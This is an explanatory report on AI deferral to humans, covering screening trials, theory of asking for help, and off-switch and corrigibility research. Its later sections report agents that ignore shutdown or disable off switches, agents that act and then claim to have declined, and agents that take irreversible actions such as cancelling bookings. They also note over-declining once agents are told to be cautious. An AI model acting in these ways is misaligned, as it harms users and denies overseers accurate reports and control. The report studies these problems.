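In other tasks, people and models are good at different things. Radiologists were better at recognizing cirrhosis on liver scans, and a model was better at recognizing early scarring, according to *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*. A system that chose between them cut the number of scans needing a radiologist by 74% to 92%.

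Laboratory studies often build in a difference in ability between the experts and the classifier. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) pairs a deliberately weak classifier with simulated experts who are always right about 8 of 10 types of image and always wrong about the other 2. According to the paper, the system rarely defers if the experts are too weak, and the classifier becomes redundant if they are nearly perfect. Gains in such experiments are therefore poor evidence of how much deferral would help with real experts.

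### Trials in breast cancer screening

The best field evidence comes from mammography, the X-ray screening of healthy women for breast cancer. In many screening programs, two radiologists read every scan. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

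AI-supported mammography screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports in its final results that screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both. Interval cancers occurred in 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, but the confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates ran from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial therefore met its goal of ruling out a rate more than 20% worse, but it did not show that AI reduced interval cancers.

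MASAI is only a partial test of escalation. A radiologist read every scan, so the software determined only whether a second radiologist would read it too. It assigned second readings to the scans most likely to show cancer, which aren't necessarily the ones it was most likely to get wrong. And because radiologists saw the software's marks on suspicious areas, the trial can't separate the benefit of those marks from the benefit of choosing how many radiologists read each scan.

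The German PRAIM study used a system closer to selective prediction. The study followed 461,818 women at 12 sites and was reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025). The software tagged 57% of scans as normal and 1.5% as highly suspicious, and left the rest unclassified. Two radiologists still read every scan. If a radiologist using the AI viewer judged a scan tagged as highly suspicious to be normal, the software showed an alert prompting a second look.

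Radiologists using the AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called back slightly fewer women for further tests. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each scan, so the study was not randomized, and some used it mostly for scans it had already tagged as normal. The researchers adjusted for this, and the result held under several other methods of analysis.

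Most of the corrections recorded in PRAIM came from the software. Its alerts led radiologists to 204 cancers on scans they had first read as normal. Radiologists found 20 cancers among about 155,000 scans that the software had tagged as normal. The researchers calculated that leaving all the normal-tagged scans unread would still have found 16.7% more cancers than standard reading, with 15% fewer women called back, but those 20 cancers would have been missed and the women told they were healthy. The study hadn't yet followed the women for long enough to count cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

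Google's CoDoC system applies learning to defer more directly, using past cases to learn when to rely on an AI model's reading and when to rely on clinicians. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2023) tested it on scans from a UK breast screening program. Compared with standard reading, it produced 25% fewer false alarms without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false alarms by 5% to 15% with three of five commercial AI systems. But Google DeepMind (2023) describes these as "hypothetical medical settings". The tests used existing data, so no clinician had to handle a workload of only the cases CoDoC deferred.

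Screening is a favorable setting for this kind of system. The women are in a set age range, and radiographers take the same four views of each. PRAIM's software used thresholds based on earlier German screening data, its maker monitored the output throughout, and radiologists had training before they started. They also had time to think, typically spending 16 seconds on a scan tagged as normal and 99 seconds on one with an alert, and they could take a doubtful case to a meeting with a senior colleague. A remote worker helping a stopped robotaxi has few of these advantages.

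### Experts who get tired or run out of time

An expert's accuracy can change within a day. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared 83% of healthy scans in the early morning but 72% in the late morning. The standard theory assumes that accuracy never changes, so Mou and colleagues let the deferral score depend on the time and on whether the expert's recent answers were right.

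The method was tested on an image-labeling task, with simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real people. It improved accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points over ordinary learning to defer. Gains were similar when the real people's recorded answers replaced the simulated ones, though the smallest could have been due to chance. Most of the benefit came from learning when each expert usually got worse. Withholding all feedback about the experts' recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points.

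When an expert gets tired, this system defers fewer cases. That improves accuracy if the model's confidence is reliable, but it is risky with unfamiliar cases, where a model can be wrong with high confidence. The system also estimates the expert's current performance only from the cases it defers, so if it rarely defers, it can't detect when the expert has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring an occasional case to check.

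Experts may also go off shift or leave. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for a changing group of experts in which the system finds out only whether the answer it chose was right. The paper measures performance by regret, the difference between the system's total loss and that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. Over T decisions, expected regret grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the bound on average regret per decision shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/3), and halving it takes eight times as many decisions. To learn, the system must sometimes choose at random among the possible answers and the available experts, which would be hard to justify when a wrong choice could kill someone.

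Another assumption is that experts have unlimited time. If they can take only a fixed number of cases, the system should send those where their advantage over the model is greatest. But the number of cases can itself affect their accuracy. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model is right on 60% of the cases it might defer. A reviewer would be right on 95% if they had almost nothing to do, but their accuracy drops by a tenth of a percentage point for each case they receive that day. If they receive n cases, they prevent

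n × (0.95 − 0.001n − 0.60)

errors. Sending 100 cases prevents 25 errors, and sending 175 prevents about 31, the most possible. Sending 250 prevents only 25 again, and at 350 the reviewer is no better than the model. A system that assumed the reviewer was always 95% accurate would keep sending more. According to Mou and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues (2026) account for this by modeling accuracy as a function of cumulative workload and limiting how much the system can defer.

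Hospitals already base the number of scans AI flags for human review partly on the staff they have. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, AI checked scans after two radiologists had read them and flagged some for another review. It flagged about 11% in the pilots. Before putting the system into regular use, the team raised the threshold for flagging to suit the site's reviewing capacity, and the share fell to 7.4%. Across all three phases, the extra reviews found 24 more cancers and led to 70 more women being called back.

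Automation can also leave people with a harder mix of work. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* simulated replacing one of the two radiologists with AI on 275,900 past cases. Total human workload fell by 30% to 45%, but the share of cases that needed a person to settle a disagreement rose from 3.3% to 12.3%.

### Errors that matter more than others

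The joint loss counts every error as 1, so minimizing it can assign a case to the wrong decision-maker when some errors do more harm than others. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time on some kind of case and an expert is right 97% of the time, but a model error does 10 units of harm and an expert error does 1, perhaps because an unsure expert orders another test. A rule based on accuracy would leave the case with the model, even though the expected harm is 0.10 if the model decides and 0.03 if the expert does.

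Developers can include harm in the loss instead, but the guarantees are then harder to use. In the bound above, raising the worst possible cost C from 1 to 1,000 means the surrogate must get a thousand times closer to its minimum to guarantee the same gap of 0.02. The system also needs an estimate of how well the expert handles severe cases, which developers can't measure if they have hardly any examples.

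In breast screening, the severity of the cancers found matters as well as their number. In PRAIM, much of the increase in detection came from ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer that may never become dangerous. Detection of this form rose by 68%, while detection of invasive cancer rose by 8%, an increase that could have been due to chance. Counting all cancers equally may therefore overstate the benefit. MASAI's results are more encouraging. The AI group had 75 invasive interval cancers, compared with 89 in the other group, and 38 that had reached a more advanced tumor stage, compared with 48. Gommers and colleagues report these counts descriptively and don't claim that AI caused the differences.

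These trials are good evidence that sharing work between software and trained readers can reduce average error. But they are far too small to rule out rare disasters, since MASAI's AI group included only about 53,000 women. Each misreading in screening also affects only one woman, which limits the harm it can do.

A fault that affects many scans at once could do much more damage. In the UK's GEMINI study, described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, an old computer system kept timing out, so the scans of 4,992 women, 29% of the total, never reached the AI. Radiologists were reading every scan anyway and found cancer at almost the same rate in the affected women as in the others. If a hospital stopped reading scans that its software tagged as normal, a fault that wrongly applied that tag could clear thousands of women before anyone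 looked at their scans.

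## Can asking for help guarantee that catastrophe is avoided?

Selective prediction and learning to defer both aim for a low average loss, so enough good decisions can outweigh a disaster, even though no number of successful operations makes up for a fatal one. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied whether an agent can keep its total chance of catastrophe low by asking for help, without having to ask forever. They define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, such as a serious medical error or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

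In their model, the agent goes through T rounds. In round t it observes an input x_t, then either chooses an action y_t itself or queries a mentor and does what the mentor would do. The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) is the chance of getting through that round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through every round is the product

μ_1(x_1, y_1) × μ_2(x_2, y_2) × … × μ_T(x_T, y_T)

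The agent never observes these payoffs, because in real life people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers.

Multiplying the payoffs makes small risks matter. If each round carries a 0.1% risk, the average payoff is still 99.9%, but the chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Over 10,000 rounds, it falls to about 1 in 22,000. To have a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds, an agent can take a risk of only about 0.001% in each.

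Regret here is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Researchers in online learning, where an agent learns while it acts, usually require only that the average regret per round shrink toward zero. The total regret can still keep growing, and with it the chance of a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues want the total regret to approach zero as the number of rounds, T, grows, which means that an agent built to run for longer must be more careful from the start. They also want the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero.

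### Why occasional questions may not be enough

An agent can ask less over time only if old answers help with new cases. The model therefore assumes local generalization, which means that borrowing the mentor's answer from a similar case adds little risk:

|μ_t(x, π(x)) − μ_t(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

Here π(x) is the mentor's action for input x, and L is a constant. For example, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly as safe for a 3.1 mm spot.

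Even with this assumption, Plaut and colleagues proved that asking for help occasionally doesn't work in general. For any algorithm whose query rate goes to zero, there are situations in which the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause one if it runs for long enough. This is true even if the agent knows all the inputs in advance.

The proof divides the possible inputs, say the numbers from 0 to 1, into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, while the other carries a small risk that peaks in the middle and falls to zero at the edges. A separate coin toss determines which action is safe in each section, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer about another. In a section where it has never asked for help, the agent can only guess, and it is wrong about half the time.

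Local generalization keeps the risk of each wrong guess small, and narrower sections make it smaller. The proof uses more sections than the agent has queries, so the agent must guess in some of them, but far fewer sections than rounds, so that the small risks add up. Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 queries, with L equal to 1. A wrong guess then carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. The agent can ask about at most a tenth of the sections, so it guesses in about 900,000 rounds and is wrong in about 450,000 of them, which leaves it about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

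### When an agent can safely ask less

The mentor in that proof follows a rule with no pattern to learn. Plaut and colleagues also proved that an agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that the agent could learn in the ordinary online setting, where every mistake can be repaired.

The VC dimension of a class is one measure of how hard the class is to learn. It is the largest number of inputs that the class's policies can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than some distance" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule brakes for a distant obstacle and ignores a nearer one. In the coin-toss example, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, which grows without limit. A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are not too concentrated in a small region. If an adversary can choose each input exactly, the class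 must have a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes the adversary can force. The braking rules do not meet this stricter condition, because the adversary can keep choosing distances closer and closer to the cutoff.

The agent uses a standard learning algorithm called Hedge, which gives each candidate policy a weight. At random times, the agent asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weight of policies that would have acted differently. In other rounds, it picks a policy at random, favoring those with more weight. It takes the action this policy proposes if the mentor has already chosen the same action in a similar enough case, and otherwise asks the mentor.

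Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each one can be. With one-dimensional inputs, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds for a million rounds allow about 100 mistakes with a risk of 1 in 10,000 each, for a total risk of about 1%. For a billion rounds, they allow about 1,000 mistakes with a risk of one in a million each, for a total of about 0.1%. The share of rounds in which the system asks for help falls from about 10% to 3%.

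These bounds weaken quickly as inputs become more complex, because the agent needs many more answers before new cases resemble ones it has asked about. With 10-dimensional inputs, the same calculation for a million rounds limits total risk only to about 50% and queries to about 72% of rounds. Halving that risk limit would take about two million times as many rounds. The theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle, but it gives no useful bound for a self-driving car, because a camera image has thousands of dimensions.

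### Stricter and broader guarantees

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets a stricter standard. The learner must either answer within a set accuracy or say "I don't know", after which it observes the right answer, possibly with noise. A single inaccurate answer makes the whole run a failure. The probability of failure must stay below a chosen limit, and the total number of times the learner says "I don't know" must stay below a limit of its own.

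In one of the paper's examples, a bar has n regular customers. One of them starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another customer, the peacemaker, is there too. A learner that memorizes outcomes might have to see all 2^n possible groups, or 1,024 groups for 10 customers. A learner that lists the possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker starts with 90 pairs for 10 customers. It makes a prediction when all the remaining pairs imply the same outcome. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know", sees what happens, and removes at least one pair from the list, so it outputs "I don't know" fewer than 90 times.

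Forbidding mistakes can force a learner to answer "I don't know" far more often. Suppose an action is safe only when every condition on some unknown list holds, and there are 40 possible conditions. A learner that is allowed mistakes will make at most 41 before it learns the rule, but one that must never be wrong may have to answer "I don't know" on the order of a million times. Plaut and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing mistakes in familiar situations, where local generalization keeps them mild.

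All of these methods need the right rule to be among the candidates. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, make this easier by allowing a huge range of candidates, such as every world that a computer program could simulate. Their agent assigns a probability to each model of the world and considers the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 99%. It then picks the plan with the highest expected reward under the worst of those models. It defers to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every plan has a worst case of zero.

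Cohen and Hutter proved that this agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its chance of deferring goes to zero. They also proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before. For any such event, some model matches the real world until the event happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Past experience can't rule this model out, so if β is high enough, the agent keeps considering it and either avoids the event or defers. The chance of failure is at most (1 − β) divided by the probability the agent initially gave this model. If that probability was 0.001, a β of 0.99999 keeps the chance of failure to at most 1%.

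This approach works even for catastrophes that nobody has thought to describe, which makes it appealing for rare cases. However, the agent also avoids good events that have never happened, and the calculation is intractable except with very simple sets of models.

An agent that does nothing useful can also avoid catastrophe easily. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the earlier result to agents that must also earn rewards in a world where some actions can't be undone. In one example, an agent must choose between two unlabeled actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Some earlier definitions of regret judge an agent only on what it does in the situations it reaches, so an agent that chose the low-reward action would score perfectly from then on, because nothing it did could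 matter. The newer paper compares the agent with a mentor who started in the same place and may have ended up somewhere better. Under assumptions like those of the earlier paper, the agent's average shortfall in reward and the rate at which it asks for help both go to zero.

### What the mentor must be like

Plaut and colleagues' guarantees measure the agent's safety relative to the mentor's. If the mentor's choices carry a 0.1% risk of catastrophe per round, an agent that matches the mentor perfectly has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. The 2024 paper argues that high-stakes uses should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and where no such mentor exists, it may be better not to use AI at all.

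The mentor must also answer every query before the agent acts, and waiting for the answer must be safe. A driverless car could stop when nobody answers, but that works only where stopping is safe. The 2025 paper acknowledges that a mentor may not always be available, and suggests that agents might also learn from bad experiences that fall short of catastrophe, as people do from food poisoning.

Real experts don't follow a fixed policy either. The radiologists who cleared fewer healthy scans later in the morning would have given the agent different answers to the same question depending on when it asked.

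These models also differ from most real systems in that the mentor chooses the action, whereas a person who receives an escalated case often has to approve or reject what the system proposes. Cohen and Hutter point out that people may fail to recognize that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if they would never have come up with it themselves. A programmer who would never write a script that deletes the company's backups might still approve one that an agent wrote.

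The similarity check may be the hardest assumption to meet. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that it amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. Two scenes that look alike can require different actions, as with the loose and fixed stop signs, and a system that treats them as similar will reuse the wrong answer without asking for help.

### Does an agent gain anything by asking?

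The agents in these theorems ask for help because their algorithms require it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would choose to let a person stop it because doing so serves the agent's goal. In the game, a robot considers an action worth U to a human. It can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and let the human decide. The robot wants what is best for the human but is uncertain about U. The human knows U and, in the simplest version, allows the action only if U is at least 0.

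If the robot defers, it can expect E[max(U, 0)], because the human stops every harmful action. If it decides alone, the best it can expect is max(E[U], 0). The gain from deferring is therefore

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The gain from deferring is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Suppose U is +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. Acting is worth 0.2 on average and deferring is worth 0.6, so the gain is 0.4. If the probability of +1 rises to 0.99, the gain falls to 0.01. Deferring carries no penalty in the original game, but a penalty of 0.02 would stop the more confident robot from deferring.

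The gain can return when losses are rare but very large. The table adds two cases in which a bad outcome causes a loss of 500 instead of 1. Its last column shows the results if the human decides wrongly 10% of the time.

| Robot's belief about the action | Value of acting | Gain from asking an error-free human | Gain if the human errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of +1, otherwise −1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
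| 99% chance of +1, otherwise −1 | 0.98 | 0.01 | −0.09 |
| 1 in 1,000 chance of −500, otherwise +1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 chance of −500, otherwise +1 | 0.9995 | 0.0005 | −0.10 |

If asking carries a penalty of 0.02, the robot asks an error-free human when it estimates the chance of losing 500 at more than 1 in 25,000, the same threshold that Chow's rule would give. But if the real chance is 1 in 1,000 and the robot estimates it at one in a million, it will act without asking, even though asking would prevent an expected loss 25 times the penalty. The incentive to ask therefore protects against rare disasters only if the agent already assigns them a high enough probability.

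Human error weakens the incentive further. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. In the examples where U is +1 or −1 and the action is more likely good than bad, let p be the chance that it is good and e the chance that the human decides wrongly. The gain from asking is then 1 − p − e, so asking helps only if the human errs less often than the robot would by acting. Learning to defer makes the same comparison. In the third row, the loss is large enough to make asking worthwhile even though the human is wrong far more often than the robot.

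Developers could make an agent ask for help more often by making it less certain than its evidence justifies, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also note that a robot with another way to find out what the human wants might disable its off switch, learn more, and then decide for itself. Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an agent may not value learning at all, or may doubt that deferring would teach it what people actually prefer.

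### When the game becomes more realistic

Mistakes in the agent's model of people may be the most serious problem, because deference is meant to correct mistakes. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) argues that an AI system should accept human direction even if its code contains errors, and questions whether uncertainty about human preferences can ensure this. Freedman and Gleave's *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes an agent convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream. If the person asks for chocolate, the agent may conclude that they are embarrassed to admit their real preference. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is fallible, an agent will leave its off switch working only if it has some uncertainty.

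An agent that always obeys isn't ideal either. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Milli and colleagues showing that when people make mistakes, an agent that infers what they want can serve them better than one that follows every instruction. But the agent needs a good model of the person to do this, and someone deciding whether to trust the agent may be unable to check that model.

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, removed this assumption and found that an agent may do better by not asking, even if the human is perfectly rational and asking is free. In their example, a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows which version the deletion code was written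 for. Each combination is equally likely, and the agent can't tell the user what it knows. Running the code has these values:

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the agent runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. The older code can at worst fail harmlessly, while the newer code could crash the computer. If the agent could share everything it knew, the user could safely make every decision. But Garber and colleagues also found cases where giving the human more information, or letting the two exchange a limited amount, made the agent defer less. Sending a reviewer a little more context may therefore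 not make an agent ask more often.

Freedman and Gleave examined a version of the game that lasts many rounds. Suppose one action is worth −1 and another is worth +1, with 100 rounds to play. If the agent proposes the bad action and the human tells it to shut down, it can do better by staying on and proposing the other action next. Giving the human a "wait" button as well as an off switch solves this, because pressing the off switch then means no other action is worth trying. They also found that when asking carries a penalty, the best agent sometimes acts without asking. They consider this preferable to a household robot that asks permission before picking up each mug. In their examples, agents that ignored a shutdown command usually paused or looked for more information, and were unlikely to carry out the plan the human had rejected.

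Developers could also make deference a priority in its own right. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an agent separate goals for deference, keeping its off switch available, telling the truth, limiting side effects and completing its task. It weights these goals so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh a failure to defer. The paper proves a limit on the probability that the agent violates any of the safety goals over many steps, even if it has learned them imperfectly. Such an agent can defer without doubting its own judgment, but a person can still approve a catastrophic action that it proposes.

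## Do AI agents ask for help when they should?

Unlike the agents in those theorems, software agents that run on language models might not ask for help at all. They can usually ask the user a question, but whether they do depends on their training and instructions.

Researchers first studied this in models that only answer questions. AbstentionBench uses 20 datasets to test whether language models decline questions that are unanswerable or missing essential information (Stanford AIMS Lab, *AbstentionBench* page). Making models larger did not solve the problem, and training them to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *AgentAbstain*).

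Deciding when to ask for help is harder for an agent than for a classifier. A classifier sees the whole case before it answers, and the worst it can do is answer wrongly. An agent takes a series of actions and may find a reason to stop only after several of them. By then it may have done something it can't undo, such as deleting a file.

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works out when a model should stop partway through a task and hand it to a stronger model. The same reasoning applies to handing it to a person. Let b be the agent's current estimate of its chance of success, q the helper's chance of success, a the cost of asking, s the cost of finishing alone, and L the cost of a wrong result. Asking now is cheaper than finishing alone when

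b < q − (a − s)/L

Suppose a helper is right 95% of the time, and an agent loses 5 points for asking, 1 for finishing without help and another 100 if the result is wrong. The agent should then ask when it puts its own chance of being right below 91%. Sometimes it does better to take one more step before deciding whether to ask, because the step may show whether the task is going well. This assumes that the step does no harm, so if the next step is to delete something, the agent has to decide before taking it.

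### Finding the gaps in a task

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ask for information that they can't find or work out themselves in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They took 300 tasks that leading models could usually solve, half in software engineering and half in writing SQL database queries. They created three to five gaps in each task by removing information, making it ambiguous or contradicting it. For example, one request was to count "quick pit stops" without any definition of "quick".

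Most of the gaps become apparent only after the agent starts work. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the SQL tasks when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description.

The agents could send questions to a tool called ask_human. The tool used a language model to play the person, which supplied the missing information if a question was about one of the gaps and otherwise replied "irrelevant question". Trinh and colleagues scored the questions as follows:

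Precision = relevant questions / all questions

Recall = gaps resolved / all gaps

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either one is low. If an agent asks 50 questions, and four of them are relevant and resolve four of five gaps, its recall is 80% but its precision is 8%, and its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

The table shows the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information and then when it had to decide whether to ask.

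| Model | SQL, full information | SQL, must decide | SQL Ask-F1 | Software, full information | Software, must decide | Software Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |

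The drop is so steep partly because an agent must resolve every gap to solve a task, so it can ask about most of what it needs to know and still fail most of its tasks. If an agent has a 60% chance of resolving each of four gaps, it will resolve all four in about 13% of attempts. Given three independent attempts, it will succeed at least once about 34% of the time. That is close to the SQL results for Gemini and Claude, which each resolved about 60% of the gaps.

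The models failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing. They asked between one and two questions per task and otherwise worked from wrong assumptions. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per SQL task, but only 36% were relevant. Claude often detected a problem and submitted its answer anyway. The researchers examined 20 SQL failures in which Claude had pursued the wrong goal or made something up when it could have asked, and in eight it had explicit evidence that its answer was wrong. Better uncertainty estimates won't help much if an agent already has evidence that it is stuck and still doesn't ask.

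Training can improve how well agents ask for help. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a smaller model, with a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and up to 1 point for the share of gaps it found. Even without the points for finding gaps, asking a question raises the expected reward if the question has more than a one in four chance of being relevant. On 30 new tasks of each kind, the trained model asked more relevant questions, found more gaps and solved more tasks. Training on SQL tasks alone also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, so the model probably learned something general about when to ask.

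Instructions also help, but how much depends on the product. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) tested commercial programming agents on HiL-Bench tasks. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, solved 7% of tasks with its default settings. Its best result was 53%, after the researchers gave it an extra tool for asking questions and told it it would fail if it didn't ask. With similar changes, Claude Code rose only from 3% to 15%. It responded better to a rule against inferring missing answers from the existing code.

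### How much newer models have improved

Scores on HiL-Bench have risen a lot since April 2026. The best of the four models originally tested solved 24% of all tasks when it had to decide whether to ask. In early December, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 (released in November) at 77.3%, GPT-6 Astra at 65.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59.0%. These figures are unlabeled but appear to measure the same thing as the 24%.

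Part of the increase may come from changes in the testing, because Claude Opus 4.6 now scores 38.3%, up from 24%. Even so, Fable 5.2 scores twice as high as Opus 4.6 on the same ranking, so the original results understate how well current agents can ask for help.

The best agents still fail at least a fifth of these tasks. Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* lists Claude Opus 5 at 57% on HiL-Bench and 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a set of fully specified software tasks. The two benchmarks differ in their tasks and in the software around the model, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much harder it is to work with missing information.

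Asking for help may have lagged behind other skills partly because developers have had little incentive to improve it. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) finds that the multi-turn part of BFCL, a widely used test of how well models use tools, gives no credit for asking a question or holding back. A company that tunes its model to score well on this test will train it to proceed rather than ask.

High scores on HiL-Bench are also limited evidence that an agent will ask before doing harm. Trinh and colleagues planted at least three gaps in every task, so an agent that always suspects something is missing will be right. In ordinary work, many requests need no questions. The simulated person answered every question immediately and correctly. Noticing a missing specification is also different from recognizing a dangerous action. An agent that guesses what counts as a quick pit stop will produce a wrong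 count, which somebody can correct later.

### Acting first and declining afterwards

AgentAbstain comes closer to testing whether agents hold back from harmful actions. Liu and colleagues built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated computer systems, where agents could do things like send emails, delete files and transfer money. The two tasks in each pair were identical except for one change that gave the agent a reason to stop, such as a missing detail, a contradiction or a broken tool. To get a pair right, an agent had to complete the original task and decline or ask about the changed one. An agent that always acts or always declines scores zero, and one that decides at random whether to act scores at most 25%.

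In a test of 17 models, each pair of tasks had one that the model should complete and one on which it should abstain. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, getting 59.5% of pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. On average, the models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed, but correctly abstained on only 59.1% of the others. A model that completed one task in a pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to abstain correctly on the other. Later Claude and Gemini models were better at abstaining than earlier ones, while later GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at completing tasks but worse at abstaining. So a fall in the error rate p in the formula H = N p h (1 − r c) doesn't guarantee a rise in r, the share of errors that the system escalates.

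These models were all available by May 2026. Newer models may do better, as they do on HiL-Bench. Each model tried each task only once, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

In one example, a user asks an agent to cancel an outbound flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The agent should check that it can book such a seat before canceling. Some agents canceled first, found no suitable seat, and then told the user that the rebooking had failed, which left the user with neither the old reservation nor a new one. If a seat had been available, both approaches would have ended with the same booking, so a test that checked only the final result would have scored them equally.

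Seven models also canceled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. The contradiction was in the original request, so they could have stopped before doing anything.

Agents acted and then claimed to have declined in 2.6% of the runs in which they should have abstained. This was more common for some models, reaching about 10% for GPT-5.1 on tasks that required changing something. In another 19.7% of runs, agents went ahead and gave no sign of a problem. In 17.8%, they held back but didn't clearly refuse or ask, so they abstained without escalating.

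In some tasks, the reason to stop could appear only while the agent was working. Agents acted too early in only 1.2% of runs of these tasks. In 27.6% of runs, they carried on after a tool returned evidence that should have stopped them. In one task, for example, the agent was told to cancel a trip only if a tool verified the traveler, and the tool always returned an error. GPT-5 tried the tool four times and refused to cancel, while GPT-5.5 tried it five times and canceled anyway.

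Agents weren't more careful when their actions had consequences. They abstained correctly on 58.5% of tasks that involved changing something and 61.8% of tasks that only called for a report. In one task, three models tried to send $5 million from a personal checking account that held $4,825.33. The transfers failed only because the account didn't have enough money.

Telling agents to be cautious helped some and hurt others. Liu and colleagues added an instruction to check every request for problems and to refuse or ask if there were any. Gemini 3 Flash's score on the pairs rose from 40% to 63%. Opus 4.7 was already fairly cautious, and its score fell from 59% to 51% because it declined more tasks that it should have completed.

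### Asking for permission

An agent may have all the facts it needs and still lack permission to act. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to clean up generated files in a Downloads folder. The agent can reasonably move an image to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, but it should ask before permanently deleting it.

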